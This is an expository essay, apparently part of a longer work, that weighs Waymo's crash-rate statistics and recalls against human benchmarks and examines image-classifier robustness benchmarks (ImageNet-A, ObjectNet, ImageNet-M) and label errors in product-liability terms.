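*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers make the human crash rate comparable to Waymo's. They take human crashes from police reports, keep only similar vehicles and roads, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human count, because people don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own to NHTSA. The usual estimate is that about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police, so the researchers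 divide the reported human rate by 0.68. If the latest figure of 82% fewer crashes includes the same correction, removing it would still leave Waymo with about 74% fewer.

Critics object that Waymo is evaluating its own safety, although it publishes crash data for outsiders to check. They also point out that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars without automatic braking. The lack of evidence about deaths is a bigger problem. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over 270 million miles at the average rate. With so few expected deaths, nobody can reliably show a reduction, even if there is one.

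The average also combines many versions of the software, including ones Waymo recalled. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles before the August 2025 release caused them to drive past stopped school buses. Their good record under earlier versions did not indicate that this would happen.

Even a serious specific fault would barely change Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles (a round number for illustration), they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo would have about 194. If a single defect then caused ten more, the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. The closed-lane and school-bus events don't affect it because they caused no crashes.

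### The argument from net safety

One argument is that regulators should tolerate a rare failure in driverless cars as long as the overall record is good. On this view, the cars prevent more harm than they cause. Recalls and bans aimed at rare failures slow their spread, so people drive more miles themselves and crash more often than the cars would. The best-known numbers for this argument come from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation. In most of the futures they modelled, introducing automated cars when they were only 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

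Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars prevent more harm than they cause, at least for injuries. It is much less clear that recalls slow their deployment. The number of cars covered rose from 444 in the first recall to 4,488 in the latest, less than three years later. Filing a recall is a small burden for Waymo if it has already updated the cars. The chains-and-gates recall came more than four months after the last car received the new software, and Waymo said it was filing to meet its reporting obligations. Losing access to freeways is a much larger burden, but Waymo had restricted freeway driving voluntarily in the spring.

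Even if both claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, that is a reason to let them on the road. But whether to tolerate a car that drives past stopped school buses depends on how it compares with an otherwise identical car that waits. Tolerating the fault makes sense only if fixing it would reduce safety overall.

Airbags are a useful precedent. In the 1990s they saved many more people than they killed, but some inflated with enough force to kill children and small adults. US regulators kept the airbags and had manufacturers redesign them.

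Waymo seems to accept in practice that a good average does not excuse a specific failure. Before the school-bus recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses, and recalled the software anyway. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better", in a statement that also praised the company's record with pedestrians. Waymo also discussed "comparative risk" with NHTSA while the agency was looking into the chains and gates. Those talks are not public, but they ended with a recall.

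### Koopman and Widen's objections

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, go further in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They argue that reducing total harm is not enough to make an automated vehicle acceptably safe.

One of their objections is that total deaths can fall while the risk to a particular group rises. Suppose crashes in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Robotaxis replace the human drivers, and deaths fall to 50, including 30 pedestrians. The city has halved its road deaths but made walking more dangerous, and the pedestrians never agreed to that trade-off.

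Peña put injury crashes involving pedestrians at "twelve times fewer" than with human drivers, or about 92% fewer, so on that evidence pedestrians benefit from Waymo more than most road users. But the recalled faults endangered road workers and children getting off buses, who make up so little of the traffic that the figure for all pedestrians could hide a higher risk to them. I don't think the recalls prove that Waymo has made these groups less safe, since human drivers also crash into roadworks, but they do show that a citywide average can't settle whether it has.

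Koopman and Widen also argue that a computer driver should be judged on its conduct, as a human driver is. A person who passes a stopped school bus can't get out of the ticket by pointing to years without a crash, because the law judges what the driver did that day. Under their standard, a computer driver's failure is negligent if a careful person would have acted differently, whatever the fleet's average. NHTSA is asking a similar question about one crash. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and is looking at whether the car was cautious enough for such a place.

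The best reply is that a fleet resembles one driver with an enormous mileage, and anyone who drove that far would do something careless. The school-bus numbers give this some support. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, when it was driving some two million miles a week by NHTSA's estimate, which makes one citation per 1.2 million miles. An association of US school transport officials, extrapolating from a one-day survey of bus drivers, estimates that motorists illegally pass stopped buses about 40 million times a year, or once every 80,000 miles or so of US driving. The survey counts many violations that citations miss, so the real gap must be smaller, but Waymo may well have illegally passed buses less often than people do, even while its software had the fault.

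That comparison still doesn't excuse the fault. People pass buses because they are impatient or distracted, and no regulator can remove those traits from every driver at once. Waymo's cars passed them because of a single priority in their software, which Waymo could change.

Koopman and Widen also consider the average human a weak baseline because it includes people the law already bars from driving. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, partly answer this objection. They compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for recent car models driven by people. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than the recent models, and 92% fewer when the comparison included older cars, so newer cars explain little of its advantage. But drunk and distracted people drive new cars too. Excluding them from the comparison requires a model of an attentive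 driver, which Waymo has built to judge individual collisions.

### What remote updates change

Carmakers have traditionally had a practical reason to leave a known fault unfixed, because each car had to be repaired individually. Honda's braking update takes a technician 18 minutes per car and reaches only the owners who bring their cars in. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars in the school-bus recall in 12 days, without dealer visits. In the risk-utility formula, $B$, the cost of the safer design, no longer includes a repair for each car. It still includes the engineering, the testing and the danger that new software will break something else, as the August 2025 release did.

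Leaving a known fault in place for good is hard to defend when repairs are this easy. It is harder to decide what the cars should do until the fix is ready. Waymo's first known school-bus event of this kind was on 22 September 2025, and the last car received the update on 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in between. About five million of those miles came after Waymo decided on an urgent update on 30 October.

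The argument from net safety is strong here. Human drivers, at the illustrative rate of four injury crashes per million miles, would have about 20 over five million miles, while Waymo would have fewer than four. Parking the whole fleet until the update was complete could therefore have caused about 16 extra injury crashes, if people had driven all those miles instead. A narrower restriction would add far fewer. If keeping the cars away from school routes at the start and end of the day removed 2% of the miles, the expected increase would be about a third of one injury crash. The Austin school district made a similar request, asking Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading.

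A quick fix also has to work. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted five incidents after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

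Checking a change to learned software takes evidence from many encounters, whereas an engineer can check a replaced bolt by inspecting it. If the fault produced one citation per 1.2 million miles, Waymo would have had to drive about 36 million miles without a citation, or 18 weeks of driving at the time, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by 90%. Waymo began sending out the school-bus update six days after deciding on it, so it must have relied mainly on simulation and other tests. That was reasonable for an urgent fix, as long as Waymo treated the following months as part of the test.

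When there is no software fix, Waymo can shrink the operational design domain, as it did for flooded roads and freeways. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case said Tesla should have done this with Autopilot. A freeway ban is dependable because the car can follow it using only its map, without recognising a cone. But NHTSA treats such limits as a stopgap. When it acknowledged the flood recall, it marked the remedy "not supplied" and told Waymo to file an amended report describing one.

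## ImageNet-A, a test made of ordinary photographs that fool classifiers

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes averages over every mile its cars drove, so a rare fault barely affects it. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias because it includes only photographs that had already fooled an image classifier, a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019; revised 2021) introduced the set of 7,500 photographs. Classifiers that did well on ordinary pictures got almost all of these wrong. Whether those classifiers were defective depends on how often such pictures turn up in use and on what a better classifier would have required at the time.

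### Choosing the photographs

ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled pictures for training and testing classifiers, and its usual version has 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues kept 200 of them, choosing them so that mistakes would be serious. Calling a Persian cat a candle reveals more about a classifier than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They also left out rare classes, abstract ones such as "spiral", and classes that tend to overlap, such as bees and honeycombs.

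They then downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife. They relied on users' labels and tags because search engines rank pictures with a classifier, which could have hidden the photographs that fool classifiers.

The researchers filtered the photographs using two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, running each version on ten crops of every photograph. They discarded a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 examples of each kind of confusion, because a few, such as Persian cat and lynx, kept recurring. Finally, they chose clear pictures of a single subject from the shortlist by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. A basic filter left 8,925, the shortlist had 1,452, and they picked 80, although hundreds more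 would have qualified.

DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, got 2.16% of the finished set right, about 90 percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%. DenseNet-121's low score shows that the photographs did not just exploit a quirk of ResNet-50.

A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains pictures of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes but that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. A good classifier should be less confident about these than about familiar objects. To test this, the researchers mixed them with ordinary pictures and ranked them all by confidence, lowest first. The score is roughly the share of pictures at the top of the ranking that show unfamiliar objects, averaged over every cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores 16.67% because one picture in six shows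 an unfamiliar object.

DenseNet-121 scored 16.11%, slightly worse than random. This is less surprising given that pictures were selected for the set because they attracted high confidence. But a driving system that calls a remote assistant or warns its driver needs some signal that it is in trouble, and the classifier's confidence was not a useful signal on these pictures.

### Natural and crafted adversarial examples

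The word "adversarial" comes from security research. An attacker takes a picture $x$ that a model classifies correctly and looks for an altered picture $x'$ that it gets wrong, while keeping every pixel close to the original:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| < \varepsilon$$

In one experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ was at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. People would barely notice a change that small.

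A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that fools a classifier. Someone who wants to fool a classifier can search for one, and anyone else can come across one by accident. If a car misreads an untouched road sign, its maker has no one else to blame. If a vandal had doctored the sign, the maker could at least blame the vandal, though even then it may have had a duty to prepare for tampering.

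Defences against crafted examples do little against natural ones. The usual defence, adversarial training, adds crafted pictures with their correct labels to the training set. A model trained this way scored 1.68% on ImageNet-A, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. In an earlier experiment with another classifier, the strongest version of this training slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet-A but cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89% to 82%.

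Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes in images often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and found that versions made more resistant to deliberate attacks can do worse on natural adversarial images. A manufacturer's good results against attacks therefore show little about how its product handles an unusual scene that nobody has altered.

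### Colour, texture and background

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the cues classifiers rely on. One classifier labelled a dragonfly a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. When the researchers changed the colours in a picture misread as a banana, the classifier got it right. Photographs usually show nails on wood and hummingbirds at feeders, so a classifier can label wood "nail" and an empty feeder "hummingbird". Classifiers can also be very confident when no shape in the picture supports the label. One labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face.

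These explanations are plausible, but they rest mostly on examples, and the paper does not measure how many failures each cue causes. The evidence on texture is mixed. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the textures of artworks, which should have helped a lot if reliance on texture were the main problem, but its accuracy rose by only 0.13 points. Perhaps repainting is a poor way to remove that reliance, or perhaps texture matters less than the examples suggest.

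*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) gives better evidence on the effect of background. The researchers cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto 1,137 backgrounds, ranging from closely related to the object to completely unrelated. All 35 models they tested did worse as the mismatch grew, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairings. Pasting can leave visible edges, but the decline remained when the researchers controlled for that. When they painted the object out and left only its original background, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. The loss from mismatched backgrounds is serious, but it is far smaller than the 90-point loss on ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only photographs that had fooled a classifier.

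Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal workings of one model, which divides a picture into patches and combines the evidence from them. Some of its answers were wrong even though many patches supported the right object. Using the patch evidence differently recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy, though they measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the method. Uber's software in Tempe likewise discarded evidence it already had. However, most of the accuracy lost to mismatched backgrounds came from pictures where few patches supported the right object.

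### ObjectNet, a hard test without selection for failure

A test can be hard even if its pictures weren't chosen because classifiers got them wrong. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. Randomly drawn instructions specified one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints, so a worker might have to photograph a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, from above. The researchers received 95,824 pictures and kept 50,000. They discarded pictures that were taken in the wrong room or showed a screen, for example, but never because a classifier had labelled them correctly.

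Six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 did 40 to 45 points worse on these pictures than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 kinds of object. The accuracy of one of them, ResNet-152, differed between the best and worst conditions by about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for background and viewpoint. When only the better conditions were counted, accuracy recovered most of the way to its usual level. This is stronger evidence about causes than a collection of mistakes, because the researchers decided in advance what to vary. In a preliminary test, seven people answered correctly about 95% of the time.

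Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the scenes contain several objects, while the classifiers give only one label for the whole picture. A classifier that named the table under a teapot would be marked wrong. The objection is fair but explains only part of the result. Taori and colleagues note that Borji still found a substantial drop after allowing for problems with the labels.

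### From a test score to a failure rate

DenseNet-121 got 98% of ImageNet-A wrong. Its failure rate in use could still be almost anything. Suppose ResNet-50 fails on a share $q$ of the photographs that a product will encounter. Another classifier's failure rate is then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

where $a$ is its failure rate on the photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong and $b$ its failure rate on the rest. ImageNet-A gives a rough estimate of $a$, and a skewed one, because the researchers also filtered by confidence and picked by hand. It gives no information about $q$ or $b$. With $a$ at 98%, the first term is 9.8% if ResNet-50 fails on one photograph in ten, and about 0.01% if it fails on one in 10,000. The finished set could look the same in both cases. The researchers would just have had to download more photographs in the second.

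We can't get $q$ from the dragonfly counts either. The basic filter left 11% of the photographs, but the ten-crop rule removes any photograph that a classifier gets right even once, and some of those left may be impossible for anyone to identify. The final 80 are about one in 1,000 of the downloads, but that fraction depends on when the researchers stopped selecting photographs. Wildlife photographers also don't point their cameras where a car or a robot does.

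Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on the standard ImageNet test scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but that scores rose steeply once models passed ResNet-50's accuracy. A modest improvement in general ability can therefore look like a breakthrough, because the test images were selected for being ones ResNet-50 got wrong.

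ObjectNet's scores are not failure rates in use either, because few homes have as many chairs on their sides as upright. But its conditions are known, so they can be reweighted:

$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_c w_c\, e_c$$

Here $e_c$ is the error rate in condition $c$ and $w_c$ is how often the product meets that condition. Suppose a household robot misidentifies 20% of upright chairs and 60% of overturned ones. A test with equal numbers of each would show 40% errors. If only 5% of the chairs in real homes are overturned, the robot's error rate in homes is 22%. Barbu and colleagues hoped their set would predict real performance better than earlier ones. It could if the weights came from a product's own records, at least for objects like those they photographed.

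ImageNet-A is good evidence that many models share a weakness. An investigator who suspects a root cause could use the set to find kinds of scenes worth testing, but would then have to measure how often the product encounters them, as NHTSA would for Tesla's cameras in fog.

### How later training removed most of the failures

In the 2021 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tried many ways to improve accuracy on ImageNet-A. Altering the training pictures raised it to 7.3% at best. Training a ResNet-50 on about ten times as much labelled data raised it to 11.4%, and the best of the newer designs they tried reached 28.2%. They also trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A itself and tested it on the remaining 20%, where it scored below 2%. This suggests that collecting failures and adding them to the training set may not fix edge cases.

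Much larger models and training sets did improve accuracy. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a "teacher" model on labelled pictures and had it label 300 million others. They then trained a "student" model, at least as large, on both sets, distorting the pictures and randomly disabling parts of the network so that the student had to learn more reliable cues. They repeated the process with the student as the new teacher. By June 2020, a revision of their paper reported 83.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A.

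The current figures come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Meta model trained on pictures paired with text. The model labels a photograph by finding the class name that fits it best, without separate training on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Parameters | Training material | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | ImageNet | 2.2% |
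| EfficientNet-L2 | 480 million | ImageNet | 49.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 WSL | 829 million | 3.5 billion tagged Instagram pictures | 61.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 480 million | ImageNet and 300 million unlabelled pictures | 83.7% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 1.9 billion (image part) | 5.4 billion captioned pictures and 22 million videos | 92.6% |

The two EfficientNet-L2 rows are the most informative because the network is the same size in both. Changing the training raised its accuracy by 34 points. The comparison comes close to identifying the kind of root cause NHTSA could use in the Tesla investigation, although it doesn't separate the effect of the extra pictures from that of the noise.

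Perception Encoder also scores 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet classes, where ResNet-152 scored 29%. It does better on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, where it scores 85.4%. The class lists probably explain much of this difference, since ImageNet-A leaves out most of the near-identical pairs, such as the two terriers. Some of the ImageNet-A photographs might also have been among the billions of web pictures used for training, which would raise the score. That is less likely to explain the ObjectNet result, because Barbu and colleagues took new photographs and put a red border around each one so that others could detect any that leaked into training data.

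These scores date from April 2025, and newer models may have passed them. A high score doesn't prove that models have stopped relying on the old shortcuts. CLIP, which learned from pictures and text as Perception Encoder did, was among the 35 models that lost accuracy on mismatched backgrounds.

### Avoidable now, or avoidable then

Suppose a robot lawnmower, sold in the summer of 2019, uses a ResNet-50 to stop for hedgehogs. The mower runs over a hedgehog half hidden by leaves. In 2026, an expert feeds the mower's recording to a current model, which recognises the hedgehog at once.

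The expert has shown that the picture contained enough information, so the maker can't argue that the task was impossible for a camera. But the expert used a model that nobody had in 2019. Under the risk-utility test, the injured party would need to show an alternative that was feasible at an acceptable cost, and the Florida statute in the Key Largo case requires the jury to consider the state of technical knowledge when the product was made.

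Even a year later, the best alternative would have been hard to use. Xie and colleagues took their extra pictures from an internal Google collection, and training their largest model took six days on 2,048 processor cores. The model had 18 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, which is a problem for a battery-powered mower that has to classify an object before its blades reach it. It is therefore fairer to compare the mower's classifier with the best model that would have fitted into the product than with the record benchmark score. Perception Encoder's smallest version, with about 90 million parameters in its image part, scores 62.4% on ImageNet-A, 30 points less than the largest.

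DenseNet and many other classifiers failed on the same photographs, which gives some weight to the argument a maker might add, that every classifier of the time made such mistakes. But most of them had learned from ImageNet alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain that academic researchers rarely use anything larger because of the computing cost. A company with a product to sell may have a bigger budget than a university laboratory. Many models can share an error because their developers all saved on computing, as well as because the technology is limited, so Judge Bloom's answer to Tesla about industry standards applies here too.

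The alternative design could also leave the classifier as it is. Hedgehogs come out mostly at night, so the maker could have limited the mower to daylight. It could also have fitted a bumper that stops the blades on light contact. Both were possible in 2019, and neither requires the mower to recognise anything. If they would have prevented most of the deaths cheaply, the mower had a defective design even if no one could have built better perception.

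Software updates also complicate the date. The maker's best defence for a hedgehog killed in 2019 is that no suitable model existed yet. That defence is a poor one for a hedgehog killed in 2026 if the mower can download new models and one that runs on its hardware became available in 2025.

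## Sorting ImageNet's remaining mistakes into serious and excusable

A mower clearly should not run over a hedgehog, but most classifier mistakes are harder to rank by seriousness, and benchmarks rarely rank them. An ordinary accuracy score counts confusing two breeds of white dog the same as mistaking bread dough for a jigsaw puzzle. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel examined every apparent mistake that a leading classifier made on 20,000 ImageNet test photographs and decided which were real and which were serious.

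### How the panel worked

ImageNet's original labels name one thing per photograph, although many photographs show several. The researchers used 20,000 photographs for which earlier reviewers had listed all the acceptable labels they could find. Their main classifier, ViT-3B, which has three billion adjustable settings, gave an unlisted answer for 676 of them, or 3.4%.

Five reviewers went through the remaining mistakes. For 221 of the photographs, the model gave an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had yet judged it. The reviewers rated each of these answers independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed on and took a majority vote. They marked ties as "unclear", which the usual scoring rule does not count against the model.

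The reviewers could see the photograph, the model's prediction, its confidence and the labels that earlier reviewers had accepted or rejected. They could also browse other test photographs of a class to see what it included. In one case, ViT-3B had predicted "taxi" for a car whose only sign of being a taxi was its yellow paint. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of the city's taxis and accepted the prediction.

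In a second round, the panel looked at everything again and rated the severity of each remaining mistake. A mistake was major if "a human who understands the class definitions would find [it] obviously incorrect". It was minor if that person would probably call it wrong, but for a subtler reason. Calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle was major, even though they had roughly the right shape. Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees was minor.

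### What the panel found

The reviewers threw out 298 of ViT-3B's 676 supposed mistakes (44%) because the model was right, the case was unclear or the reference label was faulty. For example, ViT-3B answered "fly" for a photograph labelled "bee" that showed a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. The reviewers rated about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes as major. ViT-3B's failure rate is therefore 3.4% by the old labels, 1.9% after review, or 0.8% if only major mistakes count.

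The panel also sorted the mistakes by type. The last column of the table covers a small test set that the researchers made from the major mistakes.

| Type of mistake | Example | ViT-3B's mistakes | In the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: two similar classes | Wall clock called a sundial | 242 | 36 |
| Fine-grained, but the object has no class in ImageNet | Chinchilla called a hamster | 54 | 12 |
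| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an absent object | Desk with a monitor and mouse called a desktop computer | 52 | 15 |
| Non-prototypical: an unusual example of its class | Stove called a hamper | 30 | 5 |

The results were similar for a newer set of photographs and for another classifier. In a sample of 100 mistakes on the newer photographs, the panel threw out 47 and rated about 42% of the rest as major. Greedy Soups, a more accurate classifier, made 249 real mistakes, of which 36% were major. The difference between that share and ViT-3B's could easily be due to chance.

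The researchers looked for a pattern in the classes that ViT-3B confused and found none. Most pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice, which gave little evidence of a root cause, such as a shortage of one kind of training picture.

### ImageNet-Major and its pass mark

The researchers ran three more classifiers on the photographs where ViT-3B had made a major mistake, and kept those on which at least three of the four models made one. This left 68 photographs, which they named ImageNet-Major, or ImageNet-M. They tried to list every acceptable label for each photograph and expect a good model to classify nearly all 68 correctly.

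ViT-3B scored zero, because the researchers had chosen the photographs from its mistakes. A model trained on Instagram pictures got 9 right and Greedy Soups got 19. A model that matches pictures with text had the best score, 24, although it was the least accurate of the four on the full test. As with ImageNet-A, the selection favours new models, because at most one of the original four could be right about any photograph.

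TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, distributes ImageNet-M with the corrected labels, but nobody appears to have published scores on it for the leading models of 2026. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports the closest recent result, for test photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. Two independent relabelling projects agreed that 444 of these showed only the object in the label. A separate group of 36 models, most trained on much larger collections, got 44% of the 444 right. The photographs were not chosen for being obvious to people, so it may be unreasonable to expect near-perfect accuracy on them.

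ImageNet-M defines defects after they occur. Experts review failures, agree that some are inexcusable, and require future models to avoid those while tolerating the rest. Software engineers similarly turn old bugs into permanent tests. This catches faults that come back but can miss new ones. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but made 170 on photographs that ViT-3B had got right. A model could therefore score 68 out of 68 on ImageNet-M and still make obvious mistakes that no panel has seen. Waymo's August 2025 update similarly introduced a fault that earlier versions didn't have.

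### Sorting mistakes automatically

Reviewing each new model's mistakes by hand takes experts a lot of time. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do the sorting and ran it on 962 models. The program first accepts any answer that fits an overlapping class or another object in the picture. It then looks for the mildest explanation of each remaining mistake, such as that the model confused classes an untrained person might also confuse, or named something that often appears alongside the real object. It classifies mistakes that fit none of these explanations as severe failures.

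The automated method of Peychev and colleagues left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained, and on the others it chose the same category as the panel 73% of the time. Across the 962 models, the share of unexplained failures fell as accuracy rose. Peychev and colleagues conclude that better models make fewer and milder mistakes.

But the program treats every fine-grained mistake as minor, whereas the panel judged the severity of each one separately. In the table, 48 of the 68 photographs in ImageNet-M fall into one of the two fine-grained categories. If the program put them in the same categories, it would treat as minor most of the mistakes that the panel considered least excusable, so a mistake that the program can explain isn't necessarily acceptable.

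### Obvious mistakes and dangerous ones

The panel rated how wrong an answer looks, not how much harm it could do. Mistaking dough for a jigsaw puzzle hurts nobody. An app could kill someone by mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible lookalike, though this is a fine-grained error that even an expert might find subtle.

If people check a product's answers, obvious mistakes may even be safer than subtle ones. Suppose a product makes 100 mistakes, 40 obvious and 60 subtle, and its users catch 95% of the obvious ones but only 20% of the subtle ones (both catch rates are invented). Then 2 obvious mistakes and 48 subtle ones get through. In a driverless car, nobody checks the answers, so all 100 get through.

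To measure danger, someone has to put a cost on each confusion:

$$\text{harm} = \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is how often the product classifies an object of class $i$ as class $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the resulting damage. ImageNet-M in effect sets $c_{ij}$ to one for obvious mistakes and zero for the rest. The panel had little basis for more precise values, because ImageNet isn't tied to a product. A carmaker knows what its car does when it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, so it should set $c_{ij}$ according to the damage.

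The obviousness of a mistake is more useful as evidence on other questions. An obvious mistake can't be blamed on the camera, and it counts against the maker under the consumer-expectations test.

### Reviewers who know the answer

The reviewers saw the accepted labels before they judged how serious each mistake was, which could have made them too harsh. A stove that resembles a hamper may look obviously like a stove to someone who already knows the label. The researchers did not check whether people who hadn't seen the labels would name the 68 objects correctly.

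"Obvious to someone who understands the class definitions" seems a severe standard for animals and plants, though it is fair for objects such as stoves. In an earlier study, trained people labelled 1,000 of the test photographs without knowing the answers. By the panel's corrected labels, the best of them scored 97.4%, slightly below ViT-3B's 97.8% and Greedy Soups' 98.6%. That person scored 99.0% on objects, better than either model, but only 95.4% on living things.

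Knowing the model's answer may have pushed the reviewers the other way. They probably would not have researched a particular city's taxis if ViT-3B had not predicted a taxi. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) has the same weakness. Its raters also saw the model's answer and the accepted labels, although they could, and sometimes did, call a case "undecidable".

A bigger source of leniency is that the panel reviewed only apparent mistakes, so nobody checked wrong answers that happened to match wrong labels. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that an earlier classifier had failed to recognise however the researchers cropped them. Adding the missing correct labels raised the best model's score by eight points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo also removed the wrong labels, the gain on photographs that contained any ImageNet object was only one point. In about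 13% of its original successes, the model had named something that wasn't in the picture. ImageNet-Hard has unusually bad labels, so the effect on ViT-3B's score was probably much smaller, but it would have been in the same direction.

### When the label is wrong

A wrong label can turn a correct answer into a false defect, and collecting failures makes the problem worse. Let $\pi$ be the share of all photographs with wrong labels, $f$ the share of photographs that every classifier fails on, and $c$ the share of the mislabelled photographs that every classifier fails on. The share of wrong labels among the collected failures is then

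$$\theta = \frac{\pi\, c}{f}$$

In Guo's data, 11.1% of the test photographs had wrong labels. About 21% of those were misclassified by all 66 classifiers, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Of the photographs that every classifier got wrong, 61% therefore had wrong labels. Only 11% were what the maker of a hard test wants, which is a correctly labelled picture of a single object in which no model named anything that was there.

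When every model fails on the same photograph, the label is the first thing to check. The ImageNet-M panel checked labels by hand, and AI models are not yet a dependable substitute. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool classifiers. A human volunteer found 14 wrong labels in a sample of 200 photographs, and the two models jointly flagged one of them. The volunteer couldn't decide on 60 of the 200, although the pictures in ImageNet-A had been picked by hand for clarity.

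Careful reviewers also disagree about which labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs with seven trained annotators. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the photographs showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo compared their verdicts with those from *Are we done with ImageNet?*. At least one project judged the original label wrong for 9,858 photographs, but both did so for only 3,008.

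Such disagreements can change a model's measured error rate more than years of engineering do. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, on the same 20,000 photographs that the panel had used for ViT-3B. The same answers had an error rate of 3.7% under the earlier multiple labels and 8.8% under the new ones, excluding a few photographs each time that had no valid label. The new annotators may have used stricter class definitions and so rejected labels that the earlier reviewers had accepted.

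Label errors can also change which model looks better. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* found that the small classifier ResNet-18 outperforms the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled test photographs rises by 6%. An injured person who cites a rival model as a reasonable alternative design would need to show that its higher score doesn't depend on bad labels.

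Expertise can settle some disputes over labels. One photograph was originally labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that most people can't tell from an American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". But that evidence came from outside the photograph, and a classifier has only the pixels. With other photographs, even the annotators have to guess. One shows a white cream on someone's skin that could be sunscreen or body paint, and the setting is the only clue. If a classifier picks the "wrong" one, the picture gives no grounds for calling that a defect in its perception.

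## Requirements for machine vision measured on human viewers

The panel that sorted models' mistakes on ImageNet judged each one after it was made, with the accepted labels in view. Hu and colleagues wanted a standard that engineers could write down before testing a model. Their rule is that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. For example, if people can still recognise a car through frost on the lens, the system should recognise it too.

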